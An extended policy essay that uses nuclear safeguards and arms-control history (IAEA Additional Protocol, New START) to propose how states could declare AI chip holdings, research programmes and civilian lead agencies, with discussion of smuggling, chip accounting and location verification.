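Before 1991, Iraq had an ordinary safeguards agreement. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear center near Baghdad to check declared reactor fuel, and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same campus and constructing enrichment plants elsewhere. The inspectors had no routine right to look in those buildings because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material there. They discovered the size of the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers.

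The IAEA's member states responded with the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997. A state can add it to its existing safeguards agreement, and more than 140 have done so. The older agreements mostly cover nuclear material, while Article 2 of the protocol also covers the buildings, people and equipment that a weapons programme would need.

Under Article 2, a state must describe every building on a nuclear site, including its use and, if that isn't obvious, its contents. This would have covered the buildings next to the reactors at Tuwaitha. The state must also declare research on producing or processing nuclear fuel that it funds, authorises or controls, even if the researchers use no nuclear material. It must make every reasonable effort to identify and declare private research on enrichment and on reprocessing spent fuel. Theoretical and basic scientific research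 is exempt. The state also lists factories that make specialised equipment, such as parts for enrichment centrifuges, and reports exports of such equipment every quarter.

Finally, the state gives its general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, once the responsible authorities have approved them. The first declaration is due within 180 days, and updates are due by 15 May each year. Inspectors can ask to visit a place on 24 hours' notice, or on as little as two hours' notice if it is another building on a site they are already visiting.

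An AI declaration that counted only chips and sites would resemble nuclear safeguards before 1991. Suppose the example state's army had 200 researchers using 500 chips to look for ways to train models with less computation. Their site would need about 0.7 MW, well below the proposed threshold of 2 MW, and would take 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. But a method that halved the computation needed to train a model would help a secret project as much as doubling its chips. Scher and colleagues propose restricting some AI research for this reason, and expect to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations.

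A state could instead declare every AI research programme it funds above a certain budget, with the agency in charge and a rough number of staff. Other governments would have trouble confirming the list, but the people working on an omitted programme would know that their government had lied. The state would also need to say where basic research ends, since an official could call almost any work on training methods basic mathematics. Ten-year plans would be mostly guesswork in AI, but three-year plans would cover the time it takes to build a large data centre.

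The United States accepted the whole text of the model protocol in 1998, and its version took effect in January 2009. It added one reservation, a national security exclusion, under which the protocol does not apply where it would give inspectors access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to related places and information. The United States alone decides when the exclusion applies. The other nuclear-armed states accepted less. China was the first of the five to bring a protocol into force, in 2002, according to its ministry, but that protocol mainly covers China's nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons.

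The exclusion made sense for the Additional Protocol because the protocol is meant to find secret bomb programmes in countries that have promised not to have any, and everyone already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons. Like the military exemption discussed earlier, such an exclusion would suit an AI pledge poorly. If a state insists on one, it could publish the number of research programmes it has withheld each year, alongside the ranges proposed earlier for military sites. Other governments would then at least notice if the number rose from two to nine.

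In 2009, the US Government Printing Office accidentally posted online a 266-page draft of the country's first declaration, which covered hundreds of civilian nuclear sites and activities. Officials regretted the mistake but said that several agencies had already checked the draft for information of direct national security significance. A state preparing an AI declaration should do the same check and assume that even a confidential list may leak.

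### When a new facility has to be reported

Iraq's secret plants also led the IAEA to change its rule on reporting new facilities, which is Code 3.1 in the detailed arrangements attached to safeguards agreements. The 1976 rule normally required a state to provide design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, so a state could legally build an entire enrichment plant before telling the IAEA. In 1992 the IAEA's board asked states to report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it, a version of the rule called modified Code 3.1.

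The difference became important in Iran, which accepted the modified rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one. The IAEA replied that a state could not change the arrangement on its own. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant under construction inside a mountain at Fordow, days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly. Iran could say that it had reported the plant early under the old rule, since no nuclear material had arrived, but the report was years late under the modified one. Whether Iran had broken its obligations therefore depended on which rule applied, even if both sides agreed on the facts about the plant.

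Data centers need the earlier deadline even more, because an operator can install and start using chips within weeks. Suppose the example state decides in January 2027 to build a second 112 MW site, with the first chips due in January 2029. A rule like the old one would require an entry in July 2028, while one like the modified rule would require it in January 2027, giving other governments eighteen more months to ask about the site. The earlier proposal to require an entry for a government site when a ministry commits the money follows the modified rule.

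Fordow also shows why a state making a unilateral pledge should write the deadline into the pledge and promise not to change it for sites already under way. Otherwise, the state could return to a later deadline just as construction begins.

### START and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged much more detail with each other than either published. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which they signed in 1991, limited long-range missiles and bombers. Each side updated a database of its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases every six months and sent notices of changes in between. A separate agreement covered the coordinates of each site and the site diagrams, which showed inspectors the boundaries and layout. Neither side could publish the coordinates or diagrams unless the other agreed.

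New START replaced it in 2011 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, so inspectors could check it against the database. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices and carried out 328 inspections. The public saw much less. In March 2014, for example, the published totals were 1,585 deployed warheads on 778 missiles and bombers for the United States, and 1,512 on 498 for Russia, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

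These totals used the treaty's definitions. New START counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Kristensen and colleagues count the weapons stored at bomber bases, and estimate 1,670 deployed strategic warheads for the United States in 2026, above the old treaty limit. Both counts can be right because they follow different rules. A state that declares a total for AI chips would also need to give its counting rules, or two honest governments could report different totals for the same machines.

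States were clearly more reluctant to disclose locations than totals. The United States has published how many warheads it has, but it still refuses to confirm or deny whether any are at a particular place. The plutonium forms do not list sites either. Under START, each side gave coordinates only to a rival that could already watch its bases from space and had to provide its own coordinates in return. A state that declares its AI computing unilaterally would get nothing in return for listing its sites, so it will probably be willing to publish a national total much sooner. But a total would give outsiders no addresses to check, so a private exchange of locations between two governments may be more realistic than full publication by one.

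### Suspension and expiry

The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. The data exchanges continued without them for more than two years. Governments can evidently find declarations useful without site visits, though in this case both sides also had satellites and a decade of inspections to compare them with.

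In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, saying that Russia could not allow American inspections while Washington and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped sending the data. The United States withheld its own half-yearly data in response. That May it published one more set of American totals and urged Russia to do the same, but Russia didn't.

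Without the data, the promise to respect the limits became harder to check. In a report to Congress in January 2025, the State Department said that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over it at times. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't see how many warheads are inside each missile. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, warned that losing the information would encourage each side to plan for the worst.

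A legally binding treaty thus did no more to keep the exchanges going than the voluntary guidelines did to keep China reporting its plutonium. But Russia had to announce its suspension and give a reason, and the United States could withhold something in reply. China simply stopped filing, and the other eight governments had no agreed response.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump first said that this sounded "like a good idea", then told an interviewer in January that "if it expires, it expires". *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START* (Sasipornkarn, 2026) reported that, hours after the treaty ended, Trump called for a new one instead of an extension of the limits. Keeping the limits would not by itself have brought back the data or the inspections.

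The United States wants China to join any new agreement. In its April 2026 report to the NPT conference, China said it was "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" to expect this now, because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 620 Chinese warheads, against 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian one. States with less computing power could make the same argument about AI with some reason, since declaring a small total reveals weakness, while declaring a large one may deter rivals.

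In October 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that, for the first time since the 1970s, Moscow and Washington had no arms-control treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new treaty. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents remained. That month the Kremlin called for urgent negotiations, and Trump said he was willing to discuss the subject with Putin and Xi, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* ("Russia warns of a dangerous gap").

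The three leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Washington and Moscow had last exchanged their full half-yearly figures about four years earlier.

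## Declaring chip holdings

Chips are the part of AI development most like plutonium, because they are expensive, anyone let into the building can count them, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, as Scher and colleagues point out, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A government could not easily copy this supply chain in secret, so most of the chips it acquired would appear in a foreign company's sales records.

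Scher and Thiergart would have governments track chips and their suppliers rather than rely on finding secret data centers. A secret project could split a training run among several smaller sites, but it would still need chips.

### How chips differ from plutonium

An AI chip is out of date within a few years, whereas a bomb-maker could still use plutonium produced in 1960. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. A two-year-old national total is therefore a poor guide to what a state can do now.

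Chips also differ in speed. Nvidia's B200, one generation newer than the H100, does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic. If the example state replaced 10,000 H100s with 10,000 B200s, its chip count would stay the same, but those chips could do more than twice as much arithmetic. Counting in H100-equivalents accounts for speed but ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is answering questions. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A chip account should therefore list how many chips of each type the state holds and convert to H100-equivalents only at the end, so that readers can redo the conversion.

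The biggest difference is that people can rent chips by the hour from another country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated that data centers abroad provided about a fifth of China's AI computing in November 2026, and a third of its computing on chips suited to training the most advanced models. Counting only the chips inside a country's borders would miss this computing, so the declaration needs a separate line for rented computing that gives the year's peak, as the site entries do.

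### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors check plants by material balance accounting. The operator takes the stock of nuclear material at the last count, adds whatever the plant has received or produced since, and subtracts whatever has left. The result is the stock that the plant should hold on paper. About once a year the operator measures what is really there, and inspectors call any difference "material unaccounted for". For a country's chips the sum would be:

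opening stock + imports + domestic production − exports − retirements = closing stock

In H100-equivalents, the example state's account for one year might read:

80,000 + 30,000 + 5,000 − 3,000 − 12,000 = 100,000

Now suppose a physical count finds only 96,500. At 40% utilisation, the missing 3,500 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP, enough to require an entry in the register of training runs, in about 84 days. They would draw about 4.9 MW, so if they are running together, the site list is missing a site. The account gives other governments a reason to look for the chips and an idea of how large a site to look for, though it can't show where they are.

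Some innocent explanations are likely. Chips may have broken and gone back to the maker, been in transit on the day of the count, or been thrown away without a record. But the state should find such a gap much easier to explain than a nuclear plant would, because chips are separate items with serial numbers. An honest state with good records could identify the 3,500 missing chips. Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant, by contrast, handled plutonium dissolved in acid, and its operators had to estimate how much had gone into the waste. In 2003 Japan reported that the plant held about 206 kg less plutonium than its books showed. It later cut the figure to 59 kg, still enough for about seven bombs.

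A chip balance reveals missing chips only if the state first recorded them. If the state had imported 33,500 chips, recorded 30,000 and hidden the other 3,500, its account would still balance, and someone would have to compare it with a foreign supplier's records to find the gap.

The opening stock is another weak point, because an error in it carries into every later year's total. When South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, inspectors had to work through years of operating records to judge whether its first list of nuclear material was complete. A first list of chips would be easier to check, because companies sold most of the world's AI computing power in the past few years and there is less history to reconstruct.

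Retirements are the easiest part of the declaration to abuse. If the state wrote off 12,000 H100-equivalents but kept them running in an army warehouse, it could use them to perform 10^25 FLOP of computation in about 24 days. These might be 38,000 old A100 chips, each about a third as fast as an H100. A state that had really scrapped that many should be able to produce receipts. Scher and colleagues would count every broken or surplus chip as working until officials had certified its destruction.

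Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is an example of a failed chip balance. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, but when Nvidia checked its sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The other 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than the example state owns. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The company says it obeys export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), an Argentine news report. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

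### The strictest draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues proposes the most detailed chip register so far. Each state would list every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, giving its location, the type and quantity of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment connecting them. The first register would be due within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, with updates at least every 90 days.

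States would also have to give 14 days' notice and get the approval of the treaty's technical body before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad. Inspectors could watch the move. Monitoring would begin in the factories that make the processors and memory and follow each new chip until someone installed it at a declared site. The example state's 3,500 missing chips could still complete their 84-day run between two updates, but moving them without notice would already be a violation.

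The low threshold would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They also consider phasing in the register, so that states would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. They warn, though, that a delay would give states more time to hide the rest.

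### A lighter pledge

A state acting alone has no technical body to approve its transfers, and it may not want to publish its exact holdings. It could instead publish national totals as ranges, broken down by who controls the chips. Suppose a private company owns the example state's largest site, the science ministry owns the middle one, and the defence ministry owns the smallest.

| Held by | Actual holding | Published range |
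|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 80,000 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Civilian ministries and public laboratories | 15,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| Armed forces and intelligence services | 5,000 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Most rented abroad at one time | None | None |

The separate military line is the most useful part, because with only a national total, the army could take over the private company's 80,000 chips without changing the published figure. The state should classify chips by who has the right to use them as well as by who owns them. If the defence ministry leases a company's data center for five years, the chips in it belong on the military line.

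With ranges this wide, the army could double its 5,000 chips without leaving its range, and the 3,500 missing chips would not show at all. One remedy is to publish the stock as a range but the difference between the books and the count as an exact number. A rival would learn very little about the state's total strength from an entry of "3,500 missing", and the government would have to explain the gap, though a dishonest one could invent the number.

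### Records that could feed the account

Outsiders can already fill in part of the account from company reports. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI combined earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei to estimate the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Sales figures give a good estimate for the world as a whole but a poor one for any single country, because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

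Customs records show where goods went, but not precisely what they were. World Trade Atlas points out that trade codes group AI chips with ordinary processors and PCs. The records can still reveal large discrepancies. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, since importers often record where goods were made, while exporters record their next destination.

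Export licences identify the buyer and the chip more precisely. Under the US Commerce Department's rule of November 2026, sellers need a licence to supply any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. They also need one to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments monthly. ChinaTalk, which sets out these terms, doubts that the department will enforce them. If it does, the US government will have records close to the import figures in Malaysia's chip account. Malaysia could ask for a copy, or compare its own figures with the US records before publishing.

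A chip registry would join these records by listing every chip's serial number, owner and site, and updating the entry at each sale. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining a central registry with technology that checks where each chip is. A registry alone would record only where a chip's last owner claimed to have put it.

### Checking where a chip is

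In the leading method for checking a chip's location, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most about 100 km away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't speed it up. Each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could put it in another machine near the server and have that machine answer instead.

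Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five types of location check: physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software, and electronic geolocation. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, said in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of the more than 10 million scenarios the team simulated.

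CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip has left the country but not to tell one data center from another in the same city. Military computers are harder to check because armed forces usually keep sensitive machines off the public internet, so outside servers can't reach them. A registry would then list some chips that had never responded to a check, and someone would have to visit and count them.

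As of early December 2026 no American law required these checks, though one was close. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way of detecting whether exported AI chips had gone to countries such as China. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval the Act needed agreed on 3 December to put it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

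The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements for such checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Infobae, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could carry out the checks. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

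On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software sends readings from each server to Nvidia and can help customers show American auditors where their chips are. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not given a start date or explained how it will establish location during an audit.

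Even if the Act passes, it will be less useful for a declaration than it seems. Earlier versions let companies meet its requirement with periodic inspections instead of signals. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal training, objected in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner could move chips before a scheduled visit. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The Act also concerns chips that leave the United States, so it would help Washington check other countries' chip accounts but would not help them check the American one. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would come close to creating a registry, because every advanced chip would need a licence to run and would have to check it before connecting.

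### How wrong a national total could be

Smuggling is the largest known source of error in estimates of China's chips. CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

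Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by what each might sell. The medians, about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, agree fairly well. But the first method depends heavily on what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI guessed a quarter, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

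The same report implies that China had legally bought or domestically made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the range for smuggled chips gives a total of 1.5 million to 2.8 million at the end of 2025. If Beijing had declared any figure in that range, outsiders would have had trouble disproving it. The range is 1.3 million wide, thirteen times the example state's whole stock, and allowing for errors in the legal and domestic figures would widen it.

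A government may not know how many smuggled chips its own companies hold, and declaring them would mean admitting that the companies had evaded American export controls. The rules should still require it to count every chip, however it arrived. A line in the declaration for "chips found" would let the state add chips it discovered later without inventing an import to account for them.

Domestic production is harder to check than imports because no foreign seller has a record of it. Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who gives no source for the number. Huawei's Ascend 910B is roughly a third as fast as an H100 and its 910C roughly four-fifths as fast. Depending on the mix, 572,000 chips would equal between 190,000 and 460,000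 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Memory supply limits how many AI chips China can make, much as a reactor's fuel supply limits how much plutonium it can make, so outsiders could use it to check China's declared chip production. If China declared far more new chips than its known memory supply allowed, it would either have an undeclared source of memory or be exaggerating its total. An understated total would be harder to catch, because the memory missing from the declared chips might be in storage.

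### What a total would give away

The main objection to declaring chips is that a total reveals how much computing a country could turn to military use, and how badly export controls have hurt it. China has good reason to fear the second disclosure. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that China had the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026, including what it rented abroad, and would have 8.8 million in 2027. It used these figures to urge American lawmakers to tighten the controls, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also offered its estimate for American policymakers to use. Washington could take a high official total from Beijing as a sign that the controls were leaking, or a low one as a sign that they were working and worth keeping, and press harder in either case.

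However, rivals already act on estimates, and overestimates can also do harm. In the late 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, but the United States was already building hundreds. An accurate Soviet declaration might have slowed that build-up, but it would also have exposed the weakness that Nikita Khrushchev was hiding by boasting about Soviet missiles.

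A state under export controls can reasonably refuse to publish an exact total, and will probably give a broad range at most. The United States has a much weaker case for refusing. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there, and the largest American companies tell investors roughly what they spend on it. An American total would therefore mostly confirm a strength that others already assume.

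## Naming a civilian lead agency

A government could list nearly all its chips as civilian in its chip account and still let generals decide what to train on them, so the declaration would also name the agency in charge. This entry is the shortest and the easiest to make meaningless, because most governments already have a science ministry they could name, whether or not it is in charge.

A pledge against a secret military project should define a civilian agency as one outside the armed forces, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. The word "civilian" alone might not exclude the last two, because civilians usually head defence ministries and many intelligence officers have never served in the military.

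### Five tests of a civilian lead

Suppose the example state names its science ministry, which owns 15,000 of the country's 100,000 chips. Five facts would show other governments whether the ministry really leads.

A civilian lead agency needs legal authority above all. If it can't stop a training run at an army site with 5,000 chips, the army runs its own programme whatever the declaration says. The authority should also be hard to remove. A statute is more secure than an executive order because undoing it takes a vote in the legislature, whereas a president can cancel an order alone, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rules.

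A second test is who controls the money. If the defence ministry pays for 70% of the science ministry's AI work, the science ministry is closer to a contractor than a leader. The entry should give each funder's share, which readers could compare with the published budget.

Someone also has to decide what is classified. If the defence ministry can classify the science ministry's work, it can empty the public register without taking control of any computers.

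The state should say who employs the people training its frontier models, and how many of them are on loan from the armed forces or intelligence services. A civil servant who objects to an order can resign, but a soldier who refuses one may face a court martial. Neither can lawfully publish secrets afterwards, so this test matters less than the one on classification.

Finally, the state should say who receives a finished model first. If the army gets it on 1 June and the ministry's safety testers get it on 1 September, the army has had three months to use a system that nobody else has examined.

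### Two American statutes

The United States has twice put a new technology of great military value under a civilian agency. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, and the *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* created NASA.

| Test | Atomic Energy Commission | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Owns all bomb material and almost every plant that can make it | Directs civil space work, while the Defense Department directs military space work |
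| Money | Congress funds the commission | Congress funds NASA and the Defense Department separately |
| Classification | Weapons data are secret unless the commission releases them | NASA must spread information as widely as practicable |
| Staff | Civilian commissioners, but a serving officer heads the weapons division | Civilian administrator, with serving officers on loan |
| First access | The armed forces receive weapons when the President orders it | NASA and defence agencies share useful discoveries |

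The 1946 Act followed a sometimes bitter dispute over whether the Army should keep control of the bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The supporters of civilian control won, and their statute meets the test of legal authority better than almost any other. It made it a crime for any "person" to build an atomic weapon without the commission's permission. It defined "person" to include US government agencies, and an Army officer who built a bomb without permission could have gone to prison for five years.

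The Act also let the President get around this by ordering the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces or to let them make their own. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the military had custody of nearly every American nuclear weapon, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, though it still needed presidential authority to use one.

Civilian control did not make the work public. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. Information stayed in the category until the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could be executed.

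Congress learned more than it had during the war. The commission had to keep a committee of nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed", and it reported to Congress every January and July. In the autumn of 1949 the commission and its civilian scientific advisers debated in secret whether the country should build a hydrogen bomb, and the advisers recommended against a crash programme. The public heard about the question after a senator mentioned the weapon on television, and President Truman announced in January 1950 that work would go ahead. Civilian control had brought more dissent into the government's discussions but had not made their existence public.

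The Space Act required NASA to publish widely, but gave the Defense Department any activity "peculiar to or primarily associated with" the development of weapons systems, military operations or defence. The President decided which agency got a project, and could let both work on the same thing. Each January he had to send Congress a report on every agency's space activities, but the report could not include classified information.

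The United States had a civilian space agency, NASA, but still ran a very large secret space programme. In 1961 the government set up the National Reconnaissance Office to run its spy satellites, and it did not admit that the office existed until 1992. The Soviet Union could at least track the satellites in orbit, but no rival could track a training run that way.

A pledge against a secret AI megaproject would need to give a civilian agency exclusive control, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did, and require it to work openly, as the Space Act of 1958 did for NASA. But the Atomic Energy Commission worked in secret and NASA had no control over the military space programme, so neither statute is evidence that a government would accept both conditions for a weapon-like technology.

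### Who leads in Washington

The US government's largest declared AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The official site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Its director, Darío Gil, is the department's under secretary for science. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The first year's portfolio had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

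The Genesis Mission looks civilian and is fairly open, but it does only moderately well on the tests. The Energy Department leads it under an order that a later president could cancel and that gives the department no power to stop a training run at the Pentagon. Other agencies and companies supply much of the money. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion and that companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help.

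Classification is a bigger weakness. The Department of Energy, which hosts the Genesis Mission, succeeded the Atomic Energy Commission. It still designs and builds the country's nuclear warheads and controls restricted data. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists national security among the fields the projects serve. The department is one of the few civilian agencies with long experience of running secret weapons programmes, though none of this suggests that the mission hides a military AI project.

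MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that project teams usually keep ownership of what they invent while the government gets rights to use it. If those rights extend to the whole government, as they usually do with federally funded inventions, the Pentagon can use the results too.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI, would not meet the definition of civilian. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is in charge. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists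 Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, but he now oversees the country's spy agencies. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, citing The Washington Post, noted that those agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models. If they tested new models before any civilian agency, the arrangement would also fail the test of first access.

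The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, and it will not operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). The report is due around the start of February 2027 and could recommend a lead agency. For now, a foreign government with a question about American AI could reasonably take it to Clayton, Gil, Bessent, who leads the talks with China, or the Commerce Department, which writes the chip export rules.

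The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office is the office that Craig Martell once led, under a new name. The department renamed it on 13 November 2026 and said that its existing programmes would continue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office is plainly military, since its head described its mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain". The name could alarm a rival, but the change came with no instruction to build AGI. Separately, the defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to form a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and propose policy.

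The name changed because Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed in September, told agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the two terms mean the same thing for now, but the order also asks for a draft of a new legal definition. If the United States promised today that no military agency would develop "super intelligence", the promise would cover a program that sorts the Navy's spare parts, and a new definition could later narrow it to almost nothing. A pledge should therefore define what it covers by the size of the training run.

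### China and Britain

Two Chinese bodies with AI responsibilities would look civilian in a declaration. In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, assigned the Ministry of Science and Technology to coordinate the national AI plan. The Cyberspace Administration, which is also a Communist Party office, handles the filings that companies make before launching generative AI services.

The 2017 plan also calls for military-civil fusion, a policy under which civilian and military organisations share research, facilities and technology. The aim is to set up regular channels between universities, companies, research institutes and military bodies, and to move AI technology in both directions. President Xi chairs the Party commission that has overseen the policy since 2017.

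A civilian lead agency is weak evidence of who will use a Chinese model, because China's military-civil fusion policy is meant to let the armed forces benefit from civilian work. An entry could accurately name the science ministry and still describe a system built partly for the army. Analysts disagree about how well the policy works in practice, since private companies have often found it hard to sell to the Chinese military.

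American law also promotes this kind of sharing. The Space Act made it a national objective for NASA to pass on discoveries of military value. In 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. But American legislators, courts and newspapers can challenge what a civilian agency says about its military work, and China has no independent equivalents. A Chinese declaration would therefore have to rely more on entries that foreigners can check, such as sites and chips.

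Britain's AI Security Institute is civilian in a much stronger sense. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which pays for it and employs its staff. It tests companies' models, some before release, and publishes many of its findings. It also works with the defence ministry's research laboratory and the intelligence services on security risks.

The institute would still make a poor lead agency. It was not created by statute, it can test companies' models only if they agree, and it has no power over the Ministry of Defence. It also evaluates frontier models rather than training them. Britain could sensibly name it as the office for foreign questions, but doing so would not show who controlled a British military programme if one existed.

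### Would a civilian lead make a secret project less likely?

The case for a civilian lead depends on three premises:

1. The lead agency controls every large training run that the state carries out or pays for.
2. The armed forces and intelligence services get no model that the lead agency has not already had.
3. The lead agency publishes the basic facts about every large run.

If all three conditions held, a secret military project would break the state's pledge, because there would be no lawful place to hide it. Existing arrangements don't reliably meet any of the three, so the pledge would have to establish them.

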